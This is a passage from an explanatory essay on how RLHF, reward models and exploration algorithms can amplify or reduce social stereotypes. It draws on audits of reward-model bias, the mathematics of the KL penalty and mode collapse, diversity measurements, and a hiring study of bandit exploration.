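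The reward model can fit this gap by giving 1.39 points for good writing and none for "warm and caring". Because the two features always occur together, it can fit the gap equally well by giving 0.69 points for each. If it splits the points evenly and then scores two equally well-written letters, only one of which calls the engineer warm and caring, it predicts that two raters in three will prefer that letter. No rater has expressed this preference, but reinforcement learning would now train the chatbot to describe women as warm and caring.

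Adding pairs of equally well-written letters where only one is warm would resolve this confusion. If raters chose the warm letter only half the time, the formula would give warmth no points. Real datasets contain some pairs like this, so the confusion is usually partial.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured bias toward five habits of chatbot writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each habit, they had a language model write pairs of answers to 100 questions. The answers in each pair were as alike as possible, except that one exaggerated the habit. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models trained on the same collection of comparisons.

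In a sample of 2,500 of those comparisons, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other answer had none. Although that preference was slight, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs for jargon. Across all five habits, the presence of a habit correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Lists were an exception, in that the people who judged the test pairs liked them about as much as the models did. Raters had also favoured lists more clearly in the training data, at 65.5 per cent.

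Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that RLHF can amplify a bias that tends to accompany better answers, even when the comparisons reward only quality. The bias they studied was jargon, which is not a prejudice against anyone, so the study demonstrates the mechanism but does not show that it amplifies stereotypes.

The same confusion might hurt people the ratings are meant to protect. Raters reject hateful answers, which often name a minority, so a reward model could learn to mark down the name itself. Christian (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every possible single-token answer (a word or part of a word) to questions about values. Christian found biases concerning certain identity groups and suggests that training against harmful answers may have produced them by accident.

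### Stereotypes in reward models for text

The broadest audit, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), covered 27 models, of which 16 were dedicated reward models and the rest were chatbots trained directly on preferences. One test used StereoSet, a public collection of 2,123 items. Each item has an opening sentence and two possible continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. For example, one item introduces a Hispanic professor, and the continuations say either that he came to the country illegally or that he is a legal citizen. A model that ignored stereotypes would choose each type about half the time.

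Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 scored gender stereotypes significantly higher than their opposites, and 12 scored stereotypes about occupations higher. None showed the reverse pattern in either category. On race, seven scored the stereotype higher and seven scored its opposite higher.

An overall figure can hide bias in individual categories. Skywork-8B, the most downloaded reward model in the audit, chose the stereotype 64 per cent of the time for gender and 58 per cent for occupations, but 43 per cent for race and 40 per cent for religion. Its overall figure was 51 per cent, which looks neutral.

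A model can favour gender stereotypes without favouring men. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also tested 240 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the pronoun was male or female, such as a technician telling a customer that "he" or "she" could pay with cash. Six of the 16 models favoured the male version, four favoured the female one and six had no clear leaning. A developer who ran only this test would have missed the bias in ArmoRM-8B. It was almost perfectly balanced on pronouns, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models the researchers studied closely, at about 66 per cent.

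Small changes in wording can alter such results. On the pronoun test, adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed between 9 and 32 per cent of the individual decisions in the five models. On StereoSet, a similar instruction turned one model's overall preference against stereotypes into a preference for them, though gender leanings mostly kept their direction. The audit did not include training a chatbot with these reward models, so it cannot show how much of the bias would reach users.

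Elle gave StereoSet to older reward models and found less agreement. Two favoured stereotypes, while three showed no preference among the options, including a meaningless one. A model that cannot distinguish a sensible continuation from a meaningless one is unlikely to have learned a stereotype, so the consistent gender result may be due partly to more capable models.

### Whether the bias comes from the raters

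A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, so it could have picked up a stereotype from web text before it was trained on any ratings. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, separated the effects of web text and ratings by training several language models as reward models on the same comparisons. They then gave each model two answers that were identical except that one began "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man", and did the same with sentences about race.

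Before training, the language models differed in which groups they preferred. After training on Reddit discussions, with users' upvotes in place of raters' judgments, they all preferred the same ones. This is good evidence that the comparisons determined the preference, but these were not the groups that historical bias favoured. A model trained on Reddit's legal advice forum preferred "I am a woman" to "I am a man" about 90 per cent of the time, and "I am black" to "I am white" about 79 per cent of the time. After training on comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, the models tended to prefer "white" to "black", though less consistently, and ranked answers with no such sentence at least as high as answers with either.

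The effect could be large enough to outweigh an answer's quality. When Kumar and colleagues added "I am a woman" to the worse of two legal answers and left the better one unchanged, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

Stereotypes about race and religion seem to depend more on the starting model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that reward models built on some families of language model avoided these stereotypes much more than those built on others. Within a family, a higher rank on RewardBench, the standard test of reward models, made no difference. Developers who build on the same family may also share training data, so this does not rule out an influence from raters. But a biased reward model is not enough to show that the people who rated the answers were biased.

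### Dialects the ratings leave out

Bias can also arise because the comparisons contain too few examples from a group. Mire and colleagues studied African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They used a set of rules to translate 1,843 pairs of answers with a known better answer, along with their prompts, into African American Language. They then checked whether 17 reward models still gave the better answer the higher score.

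All 17 reward models were less accurate on the pairs translated into African American Language. Their accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The reward model preferred a refusal when the question was in White Mainstream English, the researchers' term for the standard variety, but preferred an answer that gave a number when it was in African American Language. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the datasets used to train such models, which may explain part of the drop.

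All the models also scored the original answers higher than the translated ones. The gap may reflect awkward translation as well as bias against the dialect, because speakers had rated the rule-generated text as only moderately natural. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs written by people, nine models scored African American Language higher, six scored White Mainstream English higher and two showed no significant difference. The evidence that the models lose accuracy on the dialect is therefore stronger than the evidence that they score it lower, although the accuracy result also comes from machine-translated text.

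When the prompt was in African American Language, every model preferred a reply in White Mainstream English. It is less clear whether this does harm. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American Language trusted a chatbot less when it used that language than when it used standard English. A reward model that preferred standard replies could match what these speakers want, but only by luck, because few of them are among the raters.

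### Ratings that penalise prejudice

Developers can also use ratings to reduce prejudice. They can instruct raters to reject demeaning answers, and each rejection trains the reward model to score such answers lower. Human feedback could then remove some of the racist associations a chatbot has learned from the web.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results on race support this. Of the 13 dedicated reward models with a published RewardBench score, the seven that preferred the opposite of racial stereotypes were the seven with the highest scores. All five models they studied closely also leaned against religious stereotypes, but with only 78 items, the result was statistically clear for just one. In a separate safety test, the five models chose a safe answer over a discriminatory one at least 76 per cent of the time, far better than chance, though four of them did worse on discrimination than on the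 other four kinds of harm tested.

Avoiding stereotypes can go too far. OffsetBias-8B, trained on data designed to remove biases, leaned more strongly against racial and religious stereotypes than any other high-ranking model. But given a choice between a stereotype that fitted the context and an irrelevant sentence, it picked the irrelevant sentence 69 per cent of the time. A chatbot rewarded in this way might learn to avoid a subject instead of treating it fairly.

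Both image reward models favoured White faces, even though a language model had edited HPDv2's prompts to remove bias and ImageReward's raters had scored pictures for harmlessness as well as quality. A rater can reject a racist picture but has no reason to reject an ordinary picture of a White doctor, and the preference becomes visible only over thousands of choices.

Something similar may explain why the text models resist racial stereotypes but not gender ones. Raters probably see a slur in the claim that a Hispanic professor came to the country illegally, but notice nothing unusual about a caring female nurse. None of the audits tested this explanation.

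Developers can correct a bias once they know about it. Kumar and colleagues made three extra versions of each comparison by adding randomly chosen sentences about gender to the answers and keeping the original verdict. Training on these versions taught the reward model to treat the sentences as irrelevant, which sharply reduced their effect on its accuracy with little loss of quality. It also reduced the effect of sentences about race that the model had not seen.

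## The case that optimisation favours what was already common

Training can exaggerate people's preferences even when the reward represents them accurately. The exaggeration comes from the mathematics of maximising the reward, so it can occur without prejudiced raters or a badly fitted reward model.

Suppose a chatbot can write two equally good stories about a nurse, who is a woman in story A and a man in story B. After training on web text, it writes A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. Developers then train it further with a reward model that reflects its raters' preferences perfectly.

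### Maximising the reward alone

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, begin with a case where 51 per cent of raters prefer answer A and 49 per cent prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this split into a reward gap of ln(51/49), or 0.04. If the chatbot writes A with probability p, its average reward is B's reward plus 0.04p. This is highest when p is 1, so a perfectly trained chatbot always writes A. A split of 99 to 1 would produce the same behaviour, because maximisation depends only on which answer scores higher.

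This result does not depend on the old model's behaviour. If 51 per cent of raters preferred B, the chatbot would write only about male nurses, even if it had previously written about female nurses 80 per cent of the time. Pure maximisation amplifies an old stereotype only when a majority of raters, however slim, share it.

### The penalty for leaving the old model

Standard RLHF also subtracts the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so training maximises

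average reward − β × D, where D = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the new probability of answer y, π_ref(y) is its old probability, and the sum runs over all possible answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty.

At the best possible policy, moving a sliver of probability from B to A must bring no further gain. Extra probability on an answer is worth r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)], minus a constant that is the same for every answer. Setting this value equal for A and B and rearranging gives

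π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β]

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Xiao and colleagues take this formula from the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, a method designed to reach the same result.

If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the reward gap is again about 0.405, and exp(0.405) is 1.5. With β at 1, the original odds of 4 to 1 become 6 to 1, so A's share rises to 86 per cent. With β at 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 ten times and reach about 231 to 1.

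| Raters' preference | Share of A when β = 1 | Share of A when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 80% | 80% |
| A, by 60 to 40 | 86% | 99.6% |
| B, by 60 to 40 | 73% | 6.5% |

Raising A from 80 to 99.6 per cent adds about 0.08 to the average reward and makes D about 0.20. The penalty, β times D, is larger than this gain when β is 1, but only about 0.02 when β is 0.1.

When raters have no preference between two answers, training preserves the old skew between them exactly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds for any β, so weakening the penalty does not make the rarer of two equally rewarded answers more common relative to the other. Such ties are common with automatic checks, which give every correct answer the same reward. A correct solution to a word problem earns the same reward whether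 the engineer in it is a man or a woman, so the reward does nothing to change how often each appears.

When raters prefer A by 60 to 40, no choice of β brings the chatbot's share of A answers down to 60 per cent. A strong penalty leaves it just above 80, and a weak one pushes it towards 100. When raters prefer B by the same margin, the formula works against the stereotype. The share of A answers falls below half once β is under about 0.29, matches the raters' 40 per cent at about 0.23, and overshoots to well below that at 0.1.

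So β sets how much the chatbot's answers depend on the web text behind the old model and how much on the raters. If both lean towards the stereotype, training amplifies it whatever the value of β. The effect compounds if developers repeat the process, using each trained model as the next reference model. With β at 1 and raters who still prefer A by 60 to 40, the share of A rises from 80 to 86, 90 and then 93 per cent.

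### How close practice comes to the formula

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, if the old model gave two answers equal probability and 80 per cent of raters preferred one, the trained model would give that answer 99.9999 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one, but real training does not fully reach that optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the distortion, though the target remains skewed. The penalty also prevents a literal collapse to one answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that every answer with some probability in the reference model keeps some in the best policy. However, that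 probability could be as low as one in a million, which would be of little help to people who prefer that answer.

A model's limits can make the narrowing worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, where the ideal policy would give only valid answers and otherwise stay as close as possible to the old model. If the model cannot represent that policy, it must trade validity against closeness. When β, the weight on closeness, is small, even a slight gain in validity outweighs any loss of closeness, so training tends towards a narrow set of safe answers.

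### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues use *preference collapse* to describe the extreme case where the trained model virtually ignores the minority's preference. This can happen when β is small or when the reference model already gives one of the answers almost no probability. To see how often reference models are this lopsided, they generated pairs of answers to the same prompt with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models very often gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even.

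Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of this. A model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of one half, a text ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely. But people can express the same opinion briefly or at length, and a chatbot can tell many different stories about male nurses. So one text being far more likely than another is weak evidence that the model is far more likely to express one opinion than another, or to write about female nurses than male ones.

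Xiao and colleagues' remedy, *preference matching*, replaces the penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y), which is larger for rarer answers. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward), regardless of the reference model. In the nurse example, the chatbot would write A 60 per cent of the time, however often it wrote A before. They propose the method only for questions with no single correct answer.

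The method failed when applied directly, because almost all possible strings of words are nonsense and the bonus rewarded the model for spreading probability over them. One reply from Llama-2-7B was just the word "thank" repeated. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is and is usually low for natural writing, reached 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave the bonus only to answers to which the reference model assigned a high enough probability, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

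This version brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences. Llama-2-7B's distance from those preferences, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 with β at 1. With β at 0.1, which is nearer to normal practice, it fell only from 1.53 to 1.33. OPT-1.3B improved more at that setting, from 1.16 to 0.68. In the Llama run with β at 1, the answers became more than twice as long and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. Entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the bonus is meant to encourage variety.

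These experiments show that the method can reduce the mismatch in small models, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure whether it helps any social group. Matching also preserves whatever bias the raters have. If 60 per cent of them choose the female nurse out of habit, a perfect match reproduces that habit without exaggerating it.

Later researchers have mostly extended the mathematics rather than repeated the experiments. Slocum and colleagues independently derived the same amplification. Their remedy splits the penalty into a term weighted by α, which rewards variety, and a term weighted by β, which keeps the model near the reference. An answer's new probability is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the nurse chatbot would write A 63 per cent of the time if raters preferred A by 60 to 40, and 43 per cent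 if they preferred B by the same margin.

They tested the method on Mistral-7B, another small model. After ordinary DPO, it wrote repetitive stories about a doctor and a relative, often reusing the doctor's name, gender and relationship to the patient. In both published samples the doctor is a woman called Amelia, so narrowing does not always follow the traditional stereotype. The new method made the stories more varied with less damage to the writing than the usual approach of making each word choice more random. But quality still fell as α approached 1, and the best results came from settings that still favoured the majority.

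### Whether the majority should win

Slocum and colleagues explain why favouring the majority can help. In the ratings they used, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably noise. If 60 per cent of tired or careless raters still pick the better answer, a chatbot that gives the worse one 40 per cent of the time has copied their mistakes. Xiao and colleagues likewise allow that a β below 1 may help when a reward model is imperfect, by recalibrating its scores.

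Some theorists go further and treat majority rule as a goal. In a method called Nash learning from human feedback, the model competes against a rival model, and its payoff is the share of people who would prefer its answer. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts it as an advantage that this method always gives the answer that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, when there is one. With only two answers, a 51 to 49 split produces such a winner, so the chatbot would again write A every time. The chatbot would still vary its answers when none beats all the others, for example when most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

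Shi and colleagues, three of whom helped develop preference matching, also proved that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee in general that the trained model will match people's preferences exactly.

The right target depends on why people disagree. A majority vote is a sensible way to settle which of two summaries contains an error, but a poor way to choose the sex of every nurse in every story. The raters who preferred A by 60 to 40 were comparing two stories, and none of them asked for every nurse to be female. RLHF applies the same β to both kinds of question, and the reward model's score does not indicate which kind it is.

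### A better option that is rarely tried

The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. An answer that starts out rare also has a problem along the way, which is easiest to see in the simplest kind of policy, known as a softmax policy. It keeps one number, θ, for each option and gives the option a probability proportional to exp(θ). A basic policy-gradient method then adjusts each θ in proportion to its effect on the average reward. With no penalty, the push on option i is

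push = π(i) × (r(i) − average reward)

The average reward is weighted by how often the policy currently chooses each option. An option's probability therefore rises quickly only if its reward beats the average and the policy already chooses it fairly often.

Suppose B now earns a reward of 1 and A only 0.8. If the policy chooses B half the time, the average reward is 0.9 and the push on B is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. If it chooses B only 2 per cent of the time, the average is 0.804 and the push is 0.02 × 0.196, or about 0.004. The push is about 13 times weaker in the second case, even though B earns the same reward and has a larger advantage over the average.

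With a step size of 0.1, and if every update equalled its average, B would need about 1,400 updates to climb from 2 to 50 per cent. Nearly half of them would be spent getting from 2 to 4 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, B would need only about 160 updates to reach 50 per cent. Actual training is also noisy, because it estimates each update from a sample of answers. If each sample has 16 answers, an option with a 2 per cent share is missing from 72 per cent of the samples.

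In this example B comes to dominate if training runs long enough, so the old pattern only delays the correction. But developers stop training when the budget runs out or the average reward levels off. When B's share is 2 per cent, the average reward is already 0.804 out of a possible 1 and would hardly change for hundreds of updates, so a developer could easily conclude that training had finished. A disparity can become harder to undo in this way, because once earlier training has pushed an answer down to a tiny share, raters who later prefer it seldom see it.

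When several options are equally good, the rarer ones may not survive training. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) includes a theorem about a choice among several good options and one bad one. Without a penalty, and with small enough steps, two common training methods abandon the bad option and then all but one of the good ones. One good option gets ahead by chance, and the updates then reinforce its lead. This is more extreme than the police urn with equal crime rates, where early luck also mattered but both areas kept some patrols.

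*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, rather than just to weak exploration, and proposes scaling by inverse probability as a remedy. In the example, dividing each push by the option's probability would make the push towards B 0.196 when B's probability is 2 per cent and 0.1 when it is 50 per cent, so the rare option would no longer be at a disadvantage. Ensign and colleagues' correction for patrols works on the same principle. Neither method can help an option that never comes up.

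### Measurements of falling diversity

If these arguments are right, models should give a narrower range of answers after reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined this in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. They had each model answer every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

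Most of the narrowing came before reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. In the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, SFT removed 62 per cent of the original diversity. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removed another 4 points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. In the Instruct version, which answers directly, SFT removed 38 points, DPO 23 and reinforcement learning 5. Models trained directly with reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of their diversity.

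Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think version's large early loss of diversity to its training examples, which came from only two other models. The loss was especially large on questions where people's values differ. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think version's answers became 78 per cent less diverse.

This is strong evidence against blaming reinforcement learning for all of the narrowing in modern chatbots, but weaker evidence against Xiao and colleagues. Olmo's reinforcement learning used automatic checks and no penalty, so it did not test their formula for human preferences. DPO does aim at the result in that formula, and the Instruct version lost 23 points from it. Reinforcement learning also narrowed answers sharply on some tasks with a clear reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it removed 37 per cent of the original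 diversity in the Instruct version.

Some of the lost variety was worthless, since a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues removed this effect by looking only at correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained, but only 38 per cent remained on a set of short programming problems.

A fall in diversity also does not show whether a stereotype has strengthened or reversed. The nurse chatbot's answers become more uniform if the share of A rises from 80 per cent to 99.6 per cent, which strengthens the stereotype, but also if it falls to 6.5 per cent, which reverses it.

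### Keeping the range of answers wide

The simplest defence is to keep the penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without one. With a penalty, the model kept more of its diversity but became less accurate on its training problems, and a weak starting model could hold learning back.

How much a penalty reduces success varies greatly between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a penalty with a method that replays correct solutions from earlier in training, using a very small model. On the PantryPlan task, a penalty with β at 0.3 kept diversity high, and the model solved 83 per cent of problems within eight tries, against 80 per cent with replay. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty cut success to 21 per cent, while replay reached 82 per cent.

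Researchers disagree about whether a different penalty would help. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the usual KL divergence causes a common pattern in which models succeed more often on a single try but less often over many. They replace it with measures that make the model keep rehearsing what it knew before. Xiao and colleagues had argued that changing the divergence leaves the reference model's bias in place, and GX-Chen and colleagues found that the best-known alternative can also leave a model concentrated on a few answers. Both sides may be right, since rehearsing old answers can preserve the old model's variety but also preserves its skew.

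GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead, giving extra points to good answers that the reference model rarely produces. If raters are indifferent between the two nurse stories and β is 0.1, adding 0.14 to B's reward cancels its disadvantage, and the chatbot writes each story half the time. They report more diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But the method adds points only to answers that already count as good. If raters prefer the female nurse by 60 to 40, B gets the extra points only if the developers consider its lower score good enough.

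## The case that exploration and better rewards can correct bias

Defenders of reinforcement learning say that bias persists because most decision systems never experiment. A supervised model picks people who resemble past successes, so a firm that uses one learns nothing about anyone else. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) argues that a firm should instead treat hiring as a bandit problem and give some interviews to people it knows little about, because what it learns will improve its later choices. If the firm has underrated a group, it will find out and then choose the group's members on merit.

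This argument accepts that selective feedback protects old mistakes. Its claim is that engineers can build a learner that collects the missing evidence.

### A bonus for uncertainty

A firm could explore by picking a few applicants at random, but many of those interviews would go to people whose prospects it can already predict well. An upper-confidence-bound rule directs the trials to where the evidence is thinnest. It gives each option

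score = estimated payoff + bonus for uncertainty

and picks the option with the highest score. For a simple hire rate p based on n past interviews, the bonus could be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which makes the score the top of a standard 95 per cent confidence interval.

Suppose a firm has interviewed 400 people from group A and hired 40, and interviewed 20 from group B and hired one. A's estimated hiring rate is 10 per cent and its bonus is 2.9 points, for a score of 12.9. B's estimated rate is 5 per cent, but its bonus is 9.6 points because the estimate is based on so few interviews, and its score is 14.6. This rule therefore picks someone from B, while a supervised model would interview someone from A.

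If the true hire rate for B is 15 per cent, another 80 interviews should produce about 12 hires. B's estimate would then be 13 per cent, which is higher than A's even without a bonus. If the true rate is 5 per cent, B's score drops below A's after about ten more interviews and the firm mostly goes back to A. The rule can therefore correct an error against a group, and it limits the number of extra interviews when the low estimate was right.

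Li and colleagues used a version that scores individuals instead of groups. The bonus is larger when an applicant's combination of education, work history and other features is rarer among the people the firm has already interviewed. A White applicant with a rare background can also get a large bonus.

### A test on one firm's applications

Li and colleagues had records of 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on the application alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants but less than 5 per cent of hires.

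The researchers trained a supervised model on the people the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The model predicted whether the firm would hire an applicant if it interviewed them, which is how the study defines an applicant's quality. The researchers then applied the model to the 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019, and retrained it after every 100 applicants. The exploring algorithm started with the same predictions and added the bonus. Each algorithm chose as many people each month as the recruiters had interviewed.

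| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Their chance of an interview | Other applicants' chance | Estimated hire rate of those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 2% | 6% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 11% | 5% | 27% |

The chances in the middle columns are calculated from the 2,275 interviews and each group's share of applicants. On this measure, the supervised model amplified the recruiters' disparity, and the exploring algorithm reversed it. The firm was far more likely to hire candidates chosen by either algorithm than those chosen by the recruiters. The exploring algorithm's hire rate was somewhat lower than the supervised model's, possibly because it tried candidates whose prospects were uncertain, but the two rates were almost identical by the end of the period.

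The supervised model did not disadvantage every under-represented group. Women received 41 per cent of its interviews, compared with 38 per cent of the exploring algorithm's and 34 per cent of the recruiters'.

Li and colleagues also ran the exploring algorithm without information on race, ethnicity or gender. The Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' figure, and the Asian share rose from 43 to 63 per cent. Most applicants were Asian, so the original algorithm gave little bonus for being Asian. Without the demographic information, Asian applicants stood out more because their education and work experience were less common.

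A quota did much worse. When the researchers made the supervised model's choices match the make-up of the applicant pool within each batch of 100 applicants, the estimated hire rate fell to about 10 per cent. They attribute this to the quota's rigid timing. It required about one Black or Hispanic choice per batch, even if the batch had no strong candidate, while the exploring algorithm could choose several in one batch and none in the next.

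### Estimating results for people the firm never interviewed

The algorithms often chose people whom the recruiters had rejected. Nobody knows how those people would have done, so Li and colleagues estimated it in three ways.

They began with the people the firm had interviewed. They built a model of the recruiters' preferences and compared its ranking of these people with the supervised model's. Where the two rankings disagreed, the firm had hired 17 to 20 per cent of the people the supervised model ranked higher, but only 5 to 8 per cent of those the recruiters' model ranked higher. The exploring algorithm also did better than the recruiters' model in this kind of comparison. The comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, whose best work may have been screening out hopeless candidates before the interviews.

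The hire rates in the table come from a second method, which reweights the interviews that took place. Suppose an algorithm picks 40 applicants with an unusual degree, and recruiters interviewed one in ten such people, so four of the 40 got an interview and one got the job. Each of the four represents ten people, so the estimate is ten hires out of 40. The method fails if recruiters chose those four for a strength the data don't record. This seems unlikely to matter much here, because recruiters never met applicants at this stage and generally did not see cover letters. But they did see the names of universities, while the researchers' data had only rankings.

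The third method relies on the firm's random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. The few applicants whom strict recruiters let through did no better at interview than those whom lenient recruiters let through, as they should have if recruiters could spot hidden strengths. Lenient recruiters let through borderline applicants whom a strict one would have rejected. Among these borderline applicants, the firm was more likely to hire those with high scores from either the exploring or the supervised algorithm. Those with high exploring scores were more likely to be Black or Hispanic than those with low ones, while those with high supervised scores were less likely to be.

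The methods depend on different assumptions, so their agreement is good evidence that the recruiters overlooked strong applicants, many of them Black or Hispanic. It is much weaker evidence that exploration corrected a mistaken estimate. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months. The exploring algorithm could learn from a choice only if the recruiters had also interviewed that person, so it got little new data. Its choices were more diverse because of the bonus, not because new data had corrected its early predictions.

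The researchers had to simulate changes in applicant quality to observe learning. In one simulation, the quality of Black applicants rose during 2018 until the firm would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the supervised model, which rarely selected Black applicants and so gathered little data on them. When the researchers instead made a minority group's quality fall, the exploring algorithm interviewed far fewer of its members, so exploration gives a group a chance to show its quality but doesn't guarantee it a lasting share of interviews.

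Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reward in this study was the firm's own decision to hire. If interviewers mark down Black candidates, an exploring algorithm will correctly learn that the firm seldom hires them. Job performance would be a better test, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. In that small group, both algorithms' scores tended to rise with performance, but the recruiters' preferences did not.

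### Who pays for the trial

An interview is a low-risk experiment, though it takes skilled employees away from other work and an unsuccessful applicant loses some time. A trial loan is riskier. In the earlier example of the lender that refused a whole neighbourhood, a loan there loses €50 on average if the records are right and 85 per cent of borrowers repay, but earns €50 on average if the true rate is 95 per cent.

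Suppose the lender thinks there is a one in five chance that the records are wrong. It should expect 100 trial loans to lose €3,000. If the trial loans expose a mistake, every later loan in the neighbourhood earns €50, so the trial is profitable on average if the lender would go on to make more than 300 such loans. A large bank might easily make that many. A small lender might never do so, and would have no commercial reason to find out whether its records are wrong.

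Borrowers can lose as well. If the records are right, about 15 of the 100 will default and damage their credit, although none of them agreed to be part of a test. Most of the benefit goes to later applicants and the lender. Smaller first loans would reduce the harm, as would telling borrowers that the loan is a trial. But refusing the whole neighbourhood also causes harm, which falls entirely on people who would have repaid.

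When places are limited, giving one to an applicant for the sake of exploration means denying it to someone else. In Li and colleagues' study, Asian applicants' share of interviews fell from 57 per cent under the recruiters to 43 per cent under the exploring algorithm. An applicant with a higher predicted chance of success could fairly object to losing an interview because the firm wanted to learn about someone else. The objection is weaker if the firm's ranking was already poor, as it seems to have been here. American discrimination law also restricts treating applicants differently because of race. The version of the algorithm without demographic information avoids doing so directly, but Black and Hispanic applicants gain less from it.

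### Putting bias into the reward

Trying more options does not help if the reward favours the wrong ones. The second argument for reinforcement learning is that developers can change the reward. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) did this in *BiasGRPO* with Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model that had not previously been trained with RLHF.

To score bias, the researchers first took 2,930 sentences from StereoSet and two similar public collections, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, and arranged them in 9,000 sets of four. Three commercial language models took turns picking the most and least biased sentence in each set. The researchers converted these picks into scores between 0 and 1 and trained a small reward model to predict them.

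During training, Phi-2 wrote four answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage was

advantage = (reward − average reward of the four) / standard deviation of the four

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the four answers earn 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, where a higher number means less bias. All of them are poor, but the best has an advantage of about +1.4 and the worst about −1.4, so training still moves the model towards less biased answers. The developers do not have to define a perfectly unbiased answer. DeepSeek introduced this method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for tasks such as mathematics.

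Reddy and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, and with an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second model to predict rewards. GRPO reduced bias the most on all three benchmarks. The GRPO-trained model also answered more questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, so the training does not seem to have damaged its general knowledge.

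The improvement on one benchmark, BBQ, is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the sentences for the reward model came from BBQ, and the researchers tested only questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. A model that learned to answer "cannot be determined" to everything would get full marks. The other two benchmarks measured toxic language. None of the tests had Phi-2 choose between applicants, so they cannot show whether its decisions would be fairer.

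A reward model trained on other models' judgments can also miss whatever those models miss. Reddy and colleagues recognise this risk and used three different models to reduce it, but all three might overlook the same stereotype. GRPO, like other methods that learn from sampled answers, also cannot reinforce a fair answer so rare that it never appears in a sampled group.

### When evaluators favour people like themselves

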